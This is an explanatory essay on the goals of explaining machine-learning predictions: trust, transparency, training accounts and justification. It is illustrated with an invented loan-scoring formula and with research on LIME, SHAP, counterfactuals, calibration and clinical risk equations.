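# Trust, Understanding and Justification as Separate Goals of Explaining Machine-Learning Predictions

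## Models, predictions and explanations: what the reader needs to know

An explanation of a machine-learning prediction is an account of why a trained model gave a particular output for a particular case, such as why a bank's software rated one applicant a poor risk or why an image program labelled one photograph a wolf. A "prediction" is whatever a model returns for one case, such as a score, a label or a written answer, and it need not concern the future. Researchers call the field explainable AI or interpretable machine learning. Two of its most familiar methods, LIME and SHAP, date from 2016 and 2017.

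People want explanations for different reasons. They may want to decide whether to trust a prediction, to see how the model works and where it fails, to learn how its developers built and trained it, or to find out whether good reasons support the prediction. Christoph Molnar, in the textbook chapter *Goals of Interpretability*, writes that the people who want explanations include those who build a system, those who run it, those who act on its output, those affected by the decisions, auditors, and the people whose data was used in training.

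### From past cases to a score

Training usually starts from a table of past cases. Each row holds facts about one case (the inputs, or features) and the outcome that followed (the target). For a lender, each row records what the lender knew about a borrower at the time of a past loan and whether the borrower repaid. The software then searches for a rule that predicts the outcome from the inputs. *Classify* (Gerbing, 2026) describes this search for logistic regression, one of the oldest methods. The software begins with more or less arbitrary weights on the inputs and calculates how likely the recorded outcomes would be under those weights. It adjusts the weights to make the outcomes likelier, and repeats until the weights stop changing. This process is all that "learning" means here. People choose the inputs and the target, and the software fits the weights to the past cases.

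The loan refusal that serves as the example from here on is invented, numbers included. A lender has fitted a logistic regression to its old loans and obtained a formula for the probability that an applicant will default, that is, fail to repay:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

z = −3.02 + 0.03 × debt ratio in percent + 0.20 × missed payments + 0.45 if the applicant has been in the job under a year

The second line adds up points for and against. The first line converts the total, which can be any number, into a score between 0 and 1 (e is the constant 2.718...). The lender refuses anyone who scores 0.20 or above.

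One applicant has a debt ratio of 44, one missed payment and five months in her job. Her total is −3.02 + 1.32 + 0.20 + 0.45 = −1.05, which gives a score of 0.26, and the lender refuses her.

The total z is the logarithm of the odds of default. A score of 0.26 corresponds to odds of about 0.35, or 35 defaults for every 100 loans repaid. Because z is a logarithm, adding to it multiplies the odds. Each missed payment multiplies them by about 1.22, a job held for under a year by about 1.57, and ten extra points of debt ratio by about 1.35.

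The cut-off of 0.20 is separate from the formula. Gerbing shows how much the choice of cut-off can affect errors, using a model that predicts the sex of a clothing retailer's 340 customers, half of them men, from the size of their hands. If the retailer labels as a man everyone to whom the model gives a probability of at least 0.5 of being one, it mislabels 23 women and 17 men. With the same model and scores but a cut-off of 0.2, it mislabels 83 women and only 2 men. A cut-off of 0.20 on the probability of default would suit a lender that loses four times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one, because at that probability the expected loss equals the expected gain.

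### Why nobody can read a large model this way

Real credit scoring is fairly similar to the invented formula. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trained its models by logistic regression and gave interpretability as a reason. The models' inputs included debt ratio and the number of late payments.

Lipton also offers a strict test of whether a model is simple enough to understand: a person should be able to take the inputs and the model's numbers and, in reasonable time, work through every step to the prediction. The loan formula passes easily because it is short. A longer weighted sum, with ten thousand inputs, fails, and so does a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no tests) with enough branches. Lipton concludes that no family of models is inherently readable, and that a compact neural network could be easier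 to follow than a large set of rules.

Neural networks are rarely compact in practice. They pass the input through many layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by fitted weights and then applies a simple non-linear function to the results. In *Methods Overview*, another chapter of the same textbook, Molnar points out that one prediction can take millions of multiplications, too many for any human to trace from input to output. The largest models now go far beyond that. According to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (fitted numbers). Reading them all at one per second would take almost 89,000 years, whereas the loan formula has only four.

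Moonshot published the parameters and anyone may download them, but they are still hard to interpret. Reading them all would take a long time, and even a single weight is hard to interpret on its own. In the loan formula, 0.20 is the weight on missed payments, whatever the other three numbers are. A weight deep inside a network has no label like "missed payments", and its contribution to a prediction depends on nearly everything around it, because it multiplies the output of other weights and feeds into still more of them.

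### The main forms of explanation

For a model as short as the lender's, the formula can serve as the explanation. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) starts from the premise that a simple model is its own best explanation and that only complex models need a simpler stand-in. Some developers therefore use only models that people can read. The rest rely on post-hoc explanations, which a separate method or the model itself produces after the prediction.

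One common kind of post-hoc explanation is a feature attribution, a list of inputs with a number for how much each one moved the prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which produces such a list by experiment. It makes many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and runs the original model on each. It then fits a small weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original case most heavily, and keeps only a handful of inputs. For a model that diagnoses flu, the output might be a short list in which sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts against it. LIME needs no access to the model's internals, but the weights it gives to inputs hold only near the one case. Even in the simple loan formula, one more point of debt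 ratio raises the score by about 0.6 percentage points near the refused applicant, but by about 0.3 for an otherwise identical person with a debt ratio of 10.

The choice of what to alter also matters. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Greying out patches of a photograph cannot show why the model chose that label, because the tint is in every patch.

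SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, also produces a feature attribution. It divides the gap between this prediction and the average prediction among the inputs, so that their shares add up exactly to the gap. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised this method in game theory to split a payout among players who had earned it together. Molnar's *Shapley Values* gives the example of a flat that a model prices at €300,000 when the average prediction is €310,000. A nearby park adds €30,000, the floor area adds €10,000, the second-floor position adds nothing and a ban on cats subtracts €50,000, which together account for the €10,000 shortfall. To find the cat ban's share, the method compares predictions with and without the ban for every combination of the other inputs, filling in absent inputs with values from other flats in the data, and takes a weighted average of the differences. The number of combinations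 doubles with every added input, so in practice software samples them. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among attributions that add up in this way, only one meets a short set of fairness-like conditions. One condition is that an input's share must not fall when the model changes to depend on it more.

For a weighted sum, the calculation can be done by hand if the inputs vary independently. Each input's share is its weight times the difference between its value in this case and its average. Suppose the lender's past applicants had an average debt ratio of 30 and an average of half a missed payment, and one in five was new in the job. The average z is then −1.93. The refused applicant's debt ratio adds 0.42 to that, her short time in the job 0.36 and her missed payment 0.10, which brings the total to her z of −1.05. These shares depend on the comparison group. If she is compared only with applicants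 who were also new in their jobs, her five months in the job contribute nothing.

A counterfactual explanation states which change in the inputs would have changed the outcome. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a borrower whom a lender refuses on an income of £30,000 but would have accepted on £45,000. They look for the smallest change that would alter the outcome, but add that several different counterfactuals may help a person more, since some circumstances are easier to change than others. The refused applicant described above has at least two. With a year in her job and everything else the same, she would have scored 0.18 and got the loan. With only her debt ratio changed, to 32, she would have scored just under 0.20 and also got it. A clean payment record alone would have left her at 0.22, still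 refused, even though the missed payment has a positive share in the attribution above. These counterfactuals describe only the formula, and do not establish whether she would in fact be more likely to repay after seven more months in the job.

The last form is ordinary prose, now often written by a language model. Sometimes the model describes another system's output, and sometimes it explains its own answer. The latter is called a self-explanation, and it includes the reasoning that many such models display before they answer. Prose is the easiest form to read but the least closely tied to the calculation. Lipton discusses an early case in which researchers trained one model to choose moves in a game and a second to explain the strategy in words, using human players' explanations. Training rewarded the second model for resembling what people say, so its sentences could be plausible (sounding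 right to the reader) without being faithful (matching what actually produced the choice).

Given the loan applicant's file, a language model might write that the lender refused her because her debts are high for her income and she has recently changed jobs. This explanation reads well, but on job history the formula includes only whether she has been in her job for less than a year, and as far as the lender knows, this could be her first job.

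### Four questions about one refusal

Suppose that someone now asks for an explanation of the refusal. The request could mean any of the following.

1. Does the lender's record with applicants who scored about 0.26, or a check of this applicant's own file, give a loan officer grounds to rely on the score?
2. How does the formula turn facts like hers into a score, and for which applicants does it go wrong?
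3. Which old loans, which definition of default and which decisions by the lender's staff lie behind the four numbers in the formula?
4. Are a debt ratio of 44, one missed payment and five months in a job good reasons to refuse her this loan?

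## Deciding which goal a request for explanation has

People who ask why the lender refused the loan seldom say which of these four questions they mean, and whoever replies will be tempted to send the explanation that is easiest to produce. For the loan formula, that would probably be the feature attribution, which helps explain how the formula works. But a loan officer cannot learn from it how often such applicants default, and the applicant cannot learn whether it is fair to hold her five months in a job against her.

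### Why each goal needs its own evidence

The argument for separating the goals is that each defines success differently. If the goal is trust, an explanation succeeds when people rely on the predictions that deserve it and reject the others. If the goal is to understand how the model works, the explanation has to match the model. An account of the training has to be correct and reasonably complete, and a justification has to give reasons that support the refusal. Where an explanation can meet one condition but fail another, testing the first is no substitute for testing the second. For example, loan officers might all call an explanation helpful even though it misdescribes the formula. Another might describe the formula perfectly even though the formula is bad at predicting default.

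All of this depends on whether the conditions really do come apart, and a single example of each mismatch shows that they can.

A false explanation can still be convincing. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) reports an experiment in which people guessed ages with a model's help. Faulty maps of what the model had relied on did not significantly lower people's trust in it, even when its predictions were wrong.

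A true explanation can also make people distrust a model. Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine, gives an example in *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI. One model for predicting deaths in hospital relied heavily on whether a priest had visited and whether the next of kin had taken over consent. Clinicians want to know why a patient is dying, so they may distrust such a model when they learn what it relies on, even though its predictions are accurate. Shah thinks that would be a mistake, because the useful response to the prediction is to call the family, and a record of accurate predictions is enough to justify the call.

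A complete training record can leave a single score unexplained. If the lender gave the applicant the data on every old loan, its definition of default and its software settings, she still would not know what produced her score of 0.26. Someone would have to refit the formula from the record and apply it to her data, and the explanation would then come from the formula rather than the record.

Finally, a reason can be good even if the model never used it. Suppose another applicant's employer is about to close, and a loan officer mentions this in the refusal letter. This is a good reason to refuse a loan (philosophers would call it a normative reason), but the formula has no input for it, so it did not affect the score. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, point out that some software "explains" predictions in this way, with no access to the model beyond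 the one prediction.

### Earlier lists of goals, and where they disagree

Lipton's 2016 paper was largely a complaint that researchers used "interpretability" for several things at once. Lipton listed trust, knowledge of causes in the world, performance under changed conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fair and ethical decisions. These goals differ because people ask for an interpretation when accuracy on test cases leaves out something they care about, and what it leaves out varies from case to case. Lipton also noted that if trust only means confidence that a model performs well, a sufficiently accurate model would be trustworthy and interpretation would serve no purpose.

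*A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support and Recommender Systems* (Nunes and Jannach, 2020) suggests that the complaint was fair. The reviewers searched four databases in 2016 and kept 217 studies of software that gives advice and explains it. Of these, 190 proposed a technique or a tool. In 21 of the 190, the reviewers found no sentence indicating what the explanations were for, and only 40 contained any evaluation beyond a toy example. The most common purpose was transparency, and some researchers expected trust to follow from it as a side effect. Some studies aimed at persuasion, which can conflict with helping users choose well.

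Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, asked who benefits. Weller lists eight types of transparency. Six of them should be good for society as long as the explanations are faithful:

- helping a developer debug the system
- helping a user predict what the system will do in new circumstances
- letting the public get used to its strengths and limits
- letting a user check and challenge one decision
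- letting an expert audit a decision in detail, for example after a crash
- supporting safety tests and monitoring

The remaining two goals are to make users comfortable so that they keep using the system, and to steer them into some action such as a purchase. Explanations with these goals are addressed to users but benefit the company that deployed the system.

Weller cites a 1978 study to show how little content an explanation may need to soothe people. Researchers asked to jump the queue at a library copier. When they gave no reason, 60% of people let them. When they said "because I'm in a rush", 94% did, and when they gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies", 93% did. Letting someone make a few copies is a small favor, so the figures may not carry over to a refused loan. Weller's other warning, that a company can choose whichever of many faithful explanations suits it, applies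 more directly to lending. The lender could truthfully tell the applicant that a debt ratio of 32 would have got her the loan, without mentioning that another seven months in her job would also have got her the loan.

In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) distinguishes descriptive explanations, which are as faithful as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit the reader. This makes "persuasive" a very broad category, which includes cutting a decision tree from 40 levels to 10 just so that people can read it. Herman worries that if researchers score explanation methods by how people respond, methods that match people's expectations will score best, get published and be copied, and the field will unintentionally drift away from faithfulness. One remedy Herman proposes is to build the faithful explanation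 first and simplify it in a separate step, so that the two can be evaluated separately.

*Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks* (Zhou and Danks, 2020) argues that what people need to know about a system depends on what they are trying to do. Engineers, who want to change the system, need to know the causal process inside it. Users need to know what it is for and under which conditions it works. "Affectees", the people whom its output affects, mostly control only their own inputs, so they need to know which changes to those inputs would have changed the result. They can know this without learning anything about the system's inner workings, just as someone can know that a program returns x² − y² without knowing whether it subtracts the squares or multiplies x + y by x − y.

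In the Stanford HAI article, Shah distinguishes three kinds of explanation: engineers' explanations of how a model works, causal explanations of why an input led to an output, and trust-inducing explanations, which give people what they need to deploy a model with confidence. He draws them as three overlapping circles and warns that giving the wrong kind of explanation can do harm, as in the example of the priest's visits.

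These lists conflict, most of all over trust. Shah treats it as defining a separate kind of explanation. Herman puts it under persuasion, along with understanding, which most other writers would put with transparency. Weller divides it by who benefits. Much of the confusion goes away if writers stop using "trust" for both warranted trust, which a track record or a check of the case supports, and persuasion, which raises acceptance whether or not the predictions are right.

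They also disagree about whether an explanation may contain falsehoods. Weller holds that an explanation must be faithful to bring any benefit to society, and Freiesleben and König also insist on faithfulness. Zhou and Danks accept that a false claim can sometimes make a system more intelligible, if it helps people reach their goals and goes wrong only in situations they never meet. Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant that it turns down everyone with less than a year in the job. That is false, but it correctly leads her to wait seven months. If she repeats it to a friend who is also new in a job and has one missed payment, but has a debt ratio of only 20, the friend may not bother to apply, even though the formula would have given 0.15 and the lender would have approved the loan. So allowing such claims seems safe only when the person giving the explanation knows who will use it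 and for what, which they often don't.

Shah's "causal" kind of explanation is also ambiguous. He defines it by why the model's input led to its output, but his main example, discussed below, relies on what causes heart disease. Zhou and Danks distinguish the causes of a model's output from the causes of a disease, since changing a symptom may change a diagnostic program's output, but treating the symptom does not affect the disease.

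Explaining how developers trained the model hardly appears as a goal on any of these lists. Lipton's "algorithmic transparency" comes closest, but it concerns the learning procedure, such as whether training is sure to reach a single solution. Zhou and Danks mention training data among the things engineers need. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026, but apparently written several years earlier), Sheh and Monteath call such explanations "largely forgotten". Their example is a military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. The parts of the image that mattered explain that one mistake, but the people in charge would also want to know how training produced it, since that may suggest where else the system will go wrong.

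In practice, people still conflate the goals. Practitioners interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) said they used explanations for transparency, user trust and stakeholder acceptance, and the researchers classified all three as "explain to justify". *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) treats users' trust as the primary objective and help with debugging as a side effect.

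### Four things to ask

Since the request itself is often unclear, the person answering has to find out which goal it has. Four questions usually settle it.

The job title of the person asking is a useful clue to the goal of the request, but it isn't conclusive. Zhou and Danks classify people by their goals, so anyone who wants to understand a model's inner workings counts as an engineer, whatever their job, and the same person may have different goals in different weeks.

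The goal of a request for explanation depends on what the person will do with the explanation. Freiesleben and König show this with counterfactual explanations. Being told "if you were younger" is useless to someone who wants a different result next time, because nobody can become younger, but it is what someone who suspects age discrimination needs to know.

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) make this question more formal by valuing an explanation according to how much it improves a specified decision. They prove that an explanation computed only from a case's inputs and the model's prediction cannot improve the decisions of an ideal reasoner who already has both, because that reasoner already knows everything those facts reveal about the outcome. Attributions for the loan refusal are explanations of this kind. They can still help a real loan officer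 use information she already has, since she may not have taken in everything the inputs imply, but someone has to show that they do. The method needs a fact that the decision can get right or wrong, such as whether the applicant would repay. It is harder to apply to the question of whether it is fair to hold five months in a job against the applicant.

What finding would show the explanation to be wrong? Lipton argued that for people to contest automated decisions, explanations must rest on falsifiable claims and offer some way to change the decision if a claim is false. "With a debt ratio of 32 you would have got the loan" is falsifiable because anyone with the formula can check it, whereas almost nothing could show that "Our system considers a range of financial factors" is false.

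It also matters who gains if the person is satisfied, which is Weller's distinction between audience and beneficiary. An honest answer often benefits both sides, so a gain to the lender does not by itself show that the goal is persuasion. The goal is persuasion if the lender would not count the exchange as a success when the other person came away with good grounds for rejecting the score.

The table applies the four goals to the refusal.

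| Goal | Question | Evidence that bears on it | What would refute the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranted trust | Can a loan officer rely on the 0.26? | Default rates at similar scores, among loans that the lender did not use to fit the formula; a check of the applicant's file | Far more or far fewer than 26 in 100 defaulted; her debt ratio is wrong in the file |
| Transparency | How does the formula turn facts like hers into a score, and where does it go wrong? | The formula itself, or an explanation that correctly predicts its output for new cases | An altered application gets a score that the explanation did not lead people to expect |
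| Training account | Which loans, definitions and staff decisions lie behind the four numbers? | Dated records of the data, target, procedure and components | Missing loans; a different definition of default; refitting from the record gives other weights |
| Justification | Are these good reasons to refuse her this loan? | True facts about her, grounds for treating them as relevant, and the rules the lender must follow | A false fact, a reason the lender may not use, or a weightier reason on her side |

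Some of these entries are harder to apply than to write down. Whether an explanation "matches the model" can depend on the criterion used. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that published criteria for faithfulness disagree, partly over what an explanation claims about the model and which comparisons bear on that claim. For example, whether the applicant's debt ratio counted most against her depends on the comparison group. If past applicants had averaged a debt ratio of 35 instead of 30, hers would have added only 0.27, less than the 0.36 for her new job.

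### Five requests

A loan officer asks, "Can I go by this 0.26?" She wants grounds for relying on the score, so the answer should be how accurate similar scores have been, along with a check of the file. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) describes similar approaches from two practitioners. One, who worked on a system that predicts house prices, showed users what similar houses were selling for so that they could judge whether to believe the prediction. The other recommended showing how often the model had been right on similar cases, and admitted that this makes a system usable without explaining the model. The missing explanation is not a problem for the loan officer, because she asked only whether she could rely on the score.

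A developer asks why an applicant's score drops on the day she completes a year in her job. The developer wants to know how the model works, and can find the answer in the formula. The yes-or-no input for a new job adds 0.45 to the score until the anniversary and nothing afterwards. If the developer then asks why the weight is 0.45 and not 0.30, the goal has changed. Answering that question requires a training account, which covers the old loans and how the lender fitted the formula to them.

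If a regulator asks, "Which loans did you use, and what did you count as a default?", the lender should answer from its records. Even an accurate diagram of which inputs matter most would not answer the question. The same regulator may well ask the other three questions later, and the lender should treat each as a new request.

"Why did you refuse me?" is the hardest request to sort because the applicant may mean two different things. If she intends to apply again, she needs to know which changes would have got her the loan. If she thinks the refusal was wrong, she needs to know which facts the lender relied on and why it treats them as reasons, so she can dispute them. A lender that sends only the counterfactuals assumes that she accepts the rule and wants to satisfy it. It would be better to ask her which explanation she wants, or to send both.

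The last request comes from a salesperson for the company that makes the scoring software, who asks, "What can I show the branch managers so that they feel comfortable with the scores?" This fits none of the four goals. It would be met if the managers felt comfortable, even if the scores were wrong, and the company is the one that gains. This aim also appears outside sales. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists gaining people's trust as one of the end goals of explanation, and one of its test questions is whether a technique convinces people to use self-driving cars even though safety stays the same. The salesperson could turn the request into the loan officer's question by showing the managers how the scores have performed, including where they fail, and accepting that this may make some managers less comfortable.

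### Whether the goals overlap

Shah gives a counterexample to any strict separation of his three kinds of explanation, a short equation that served all three at once. For years American doctors used it to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke from nine facts, including age, cholesterol, blood pressure and smoking history. As he explains in the Stanford HAI article, engineers can follow the equation because it involves only multiplication and addition. It also satisfies anyone who wants causes, because cholesterol and blood pressure affect the risk. Doctors trusted it partly because it pointed to something they could do, such as prescribing a drug to lower cholesterol.

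In 2026 the American guideline on blood lipids replaced the older risk equation with newer ones, called PREVENT, which Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, describe as more accurate. According to the guideline's table, which appears in Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026), the old and new equations are about equally good at separating higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. The new equations are much better calibrated, meaning that their predicted risks more closely match what then happens, and they tend to give estimates 40% to 50% lower. A patient at 10% under the old equation would typically come out at 5% or 6%. The old equation was readable and causally sensible, and doctors trusted it, but it took a comparison with what happened to patients to show that its estimates were too high.

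Even that comparison depends on what the doctor wants to know. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* confirms that the old equation overestimated risk in a large American group as a whole. Among patients who were not taking statins (drugs that lower cholesterol), however, its estimates were close to the observed risk, and the new equations underestimated it. A doctor deciding whether to start a patient on statins wants to know the risk without them, so the old equation may be the better guide.

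The old equation also used race as an input. Anyone could see this by reading the equation, but reading it could not settle whether race justifies giving two otherwise similar patients different estimates. *The 2026 ACC/AHA Dyslipidemia Guideline* notes that the new equations leave race out. So one explanation can serve several goals, and a good one often will, but each goal needs its own check.

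A related objection is that transparency is one of the ways people come to trust a model, so the two cannot be separate. Ribeiro and colleagues made the classic case for this, arguing that people who can see the reasons behind a prediction can use their knowledge of the field to accept or reject it. In their example, a medical model has learned to use patients' ID numbers. This would be very hard to spot from the data and the predictions, but obvious from an explanation that listed the ID number among the reasons. More generally, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that interpretability can help people check for qualities that are hard to measure directly, such as fairness and reliability. Zhou and Danks add that trust based only on a model's track record is fragile, because the user may not know whether a new case resembles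 the earlier ones. For example, if a lender's past borrowers all had salaries, the lender can learn little from the model's overall error rate about how well it predicts for self-employed applicants.

Shah points out in the Stanford HAI article that doctors prescribe many drugs without fully knowing how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs work. Weller similarly suggests that it might make sense to allow self-driving cars without full transparency if they passed demanding safety tests and accidents were extremely rare.

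Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, take trust to mean relying on something without monitoring it much. On their account, explainability fosters trust only if it justifies the belief that the system is trustworthy and, through that belief, leads people to monitor it less. They doubt that this happens for the person using the system, because evidence of reliability alone can justify a user's belief. A doctor who studies an explanation of every output is still monitoring the system. But patients might reasonably place more trust in a doctor and a system working together if explanations help the doctor catch the system's mistakes.

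Transparency can therefore lower trust more easily than it can raise it. If the loan officer finds an ID number among a model's reasons, that is enough to reject the model. Finding debt ratio and missed payments there is only mildly reassuring, because she still needs outcomes to tell whether these factors predict default among this year's applicants about as strongly as the weights imply.

Justification depends on reliability too. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes epistemic justification, which concerns whether a model is reliable, from moral justification, which concerns whether its use is fair and legitimate, and suggests treating the first as a prerequisite for the second. If scores of 0.26 were unreliable, the lender could not defend a refusal based on one. Reliability alone does not make the refusal right, however. The developers and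 the lender have to show that the scores are reliable, because an ordinary applicant has neither the data nor the training to do so.

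## Gathering evidence that a prediction deserves trust

Nobody can test a score of 0.26 on one applicant. Her risk of default could have been 26% whether she repaid the loan or defaulted. Testing a probability takes many cases, so most of the evidence that would let a loan officer rely on her score comes from other borrowers.

### Accuracy on new cases

Developers usually start by checking how often a model is right about cases they did not use to fit it. They hold some cases back, run the finished model on them and compare its predictions with what happened. Accuracy on the cases used for fitting proves little, because a flexible model can fit random quirks in those cases as well as real patterns.

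A test result means little without a baseline. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) includes a test on 1,559 people with thin files, meaning short credit histories. The outcome the model predicts occurred in only 2.4% of them, so software that always answered "no" would have been right 97.6% of the time.

Counting right answers also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose the lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers with scores near 0.26. It made these loans before it introduced the cut-off and did not use them to fit the formula. Of the borrowers, 255 defaulted and 745 repaid. Refusing them all would have been a mistake in 745 cases. But if a bad loan costs the lender four times what a good one earns, as its cut-off of 0.20 implies, lending to them all lost as much as 275 good loans earn (4 × 255 − 745). The lender needs a probability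 that it can weigh against these costs.

Held-back cases usually come from the same time and place as the training cases, so they don't reliably show how a model will perform when conditions change. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, note that skin-cancer classifiers can match or beat non-expert clinicians on curated images, but that their performance varies a lot between datasets and settings. A lender must also wait years to learn whether borrowers repay, so even its newest usable test cases are borrowers from a few years ago, who may have faced a better job market.

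### Calibration, overall and within groups

A model is calibrated when its predicted risks match the observed risks, so that P(default | score = r) = r for every score r. The model passes this test near 0.26, since 25.5% of the 1,000 past borrowers with scores near that value defaulted.

Calibration is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that gave every applicant the lender's overall default rate would also be calibrated, but its predictions would not distinguish good applicants from bad ones. A model can also be calibrated overall because its errors for different groups cancel out, as splitting the same 1,000 borrowers by time in their job shows.

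| Past borrowers with scores near 0.26 | Number | Defaults | Default rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 255 | 25.5% | 23 to 28% |
| Under a year in the job | 400 | 60 | 15% | 12 to 19% |
| A year or more in the job | 600 | 195 | 32.5% | 29 to 36% |

The score is much too high for people new in their jobs and too low for everyone else. The applicant has been in her job for five months, so she is one of the 400. Their default rate is below the cut-off of 0.20, so by the lender's own arithmetic it should lend to people like her: 100 such loans would earn the profit on 85 good loans and lose the equivalent of the profit on 60. The answer to the loan officer's question is therefore that she can't rely on the score of 0.26 for this applicant.

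*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) separates the question of whether a gap like this is large from the question of whether there is statistical evidence that it is real. The gap for people new in their jobs is 11 percentage points. If all 400 had a 26% risk, their default rate would vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.26 × 0.74 / 400), or 2.2 points, so the gap is five standard deviations wide. With only 40 such borrowers and 6 defaults, the same gap would be only 1.6 standard deviations wide. The 95% interval for their default rate would run from about 7% to 29%, so the lender could not rule out that the 26% prediction was correct.

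Small groups can also make a bad result look good. The thin-file study reports an average gap between predicted and observed rates of 2.8 percentage points for thin-file borrowers, against 2.4 points for everyone, and concludes that calibration held up. But only 2.4% of the thin-file group, about 37 people, had the predicted outcome, so the average error was larger than the rate itself.

Errors like the invented one have occurred in real lending. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from an American online platform. The platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers trained a substitute on the same inputs. The substitute underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. The platform's interest rates suggested the same errors, because among people paying the same rate, Black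 borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men.

Coots and colleagues could correct the errors by adding race and gender to the model, though American lending law forbids using them. The usual measure of how well a model ranks people is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher score than a randomly chosen repayer. The correction raised that chance only from 0.665 to 0.667, so an auditor who looked only at ranking would have seen almost nothing wrong.

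A model can make large errors on groups that are not defined by race or gender. In *Credit Scores* (2024), 44% of people with a subprime rating on a standard American credit score defaulted. The researchers' own model predicted a much lower risk for some of them, and only 17% of those people defaulted.

### Which cases count as similar

The applicant also belongs to other groups with different default rates, such as people with one missed payment and a debt ratio of 44, and perhaps people in their first job. Philosophers call the choice between these groups the reference class problem. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that calibration within a group does not settle what a score means for one member, because that person belongs to many other groups too. A model cannot be calibrated in every group unless it predicts perfectly, since one can always define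 a group that contains only its mistakes. For example, the 60 defaulters among the 400 form a group with a default rate of 100%.

But nobody could have picked out those 60 in advance. The lender should choose groups by facts it knows when it decides, such as time in the job, and the groups should be large enough to measure. Narrower groups would resemble the applicant more closely but leave fewer borrowers to count. The lender also has to allow for chance. If it tried 100 groups, about five would fall outside their 95% intervals even if every score were right. It should therefore check whether any gap it finds also appears in loans it left out of the search.

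Software can do much of this work. The method that Tax and colleagues built at Meta fits decision trees to a model's inputs and scores to find groups of cases where the scores are too high or too low. It corrects those scores and repeats the process until the corrections no longer help on held-back cases. Meta uses the method in hundreds of models. In live tests on 27 of them, it did better on 24 than a simpler correction that adjusts all scores along a single curve.

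No such method can fill gaps in the records. The 400 borrowers new in their jobs were all chosen by the lender. If its staff approved them only when they had something else in their favour, such as savings, 15% is too low for newcomers in general. The lender now refuses everyone at 0.20 or above, so it can learn how such applicants would have done only by deliberately lending to a few of them.

### Trials in use and checks of the answer

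Good predictions do not guarantee good decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles. The participants got 37% right alone and 50% after seeing an AI system's answers, though they knew the system had been right about 76% of the time. To learn how a score affects lending decisions, the lender would have to run a trial, for example by showing the scores to officers in a randomly chosen half of its branches and comparing the results with those of the other half.

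Trials also need to compare people who have AI help with the AI alone, as well as with unaided people. In a second experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people solved 25% of the puzzles alone and between 54% and 61% with various kinds of AI help. But the AI's answers were right 60% of the time, so people with help did at best slightly better than if they had accepted every answer.

A system's track record matters less when users can check the answer itself. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a chatbot that attaches citations to its claims about a dataset, so users can inspect the steps and results behind each one. People rated correct claims as more accurate with citations than with no explanation. They rated incorrect claims as less accurate with citations than with no explanation or with the program code, perhaps because the steps were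 easier to follow than the code.

The value of checking a prediction depends on how well the person checks it. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered hard medical questions with a language model's help. They could follow links and search the web, yet those who saw the plain answers still accepted about half of the wrong ones. One participant reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident, but got half of the yes-or-no questions right, the score expected from guessing.

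The loan officer can check the applicant's file for errors, even though she cannot check whether the applicant will repay. If the applicant's debt ratio is really 32 but someone typed 44, the formula would have approved the application with the correct figure.

### Whether trust needs understanding

A lender could gather all of this evidence about a formula it had never read. Some writers conclude that trust does not need understanding. In the Stanford HAI article, Shah compares a model to a weather report. People who want to know whether it will rain tomorrow need a forecast that is usually right, but they don't need to know what causes the rain. Shah and *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) both point to drugs that people trust without knowing how they work, such as paracetamol. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu argue that this trust rests on trials and on the institutions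 that run and judge them, and that it would collapse if people thought the regulator did not care about safety.

They also argue that understanding is not enough for trust. They imagine a simple, transparent and otherwise fair program for allocating donated organs, which reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Everyone can see how the program works, and seeing it destroys their trust. (Babic and colleagues go on to argue that a model also has to be justifiable, which is a separate goal.)

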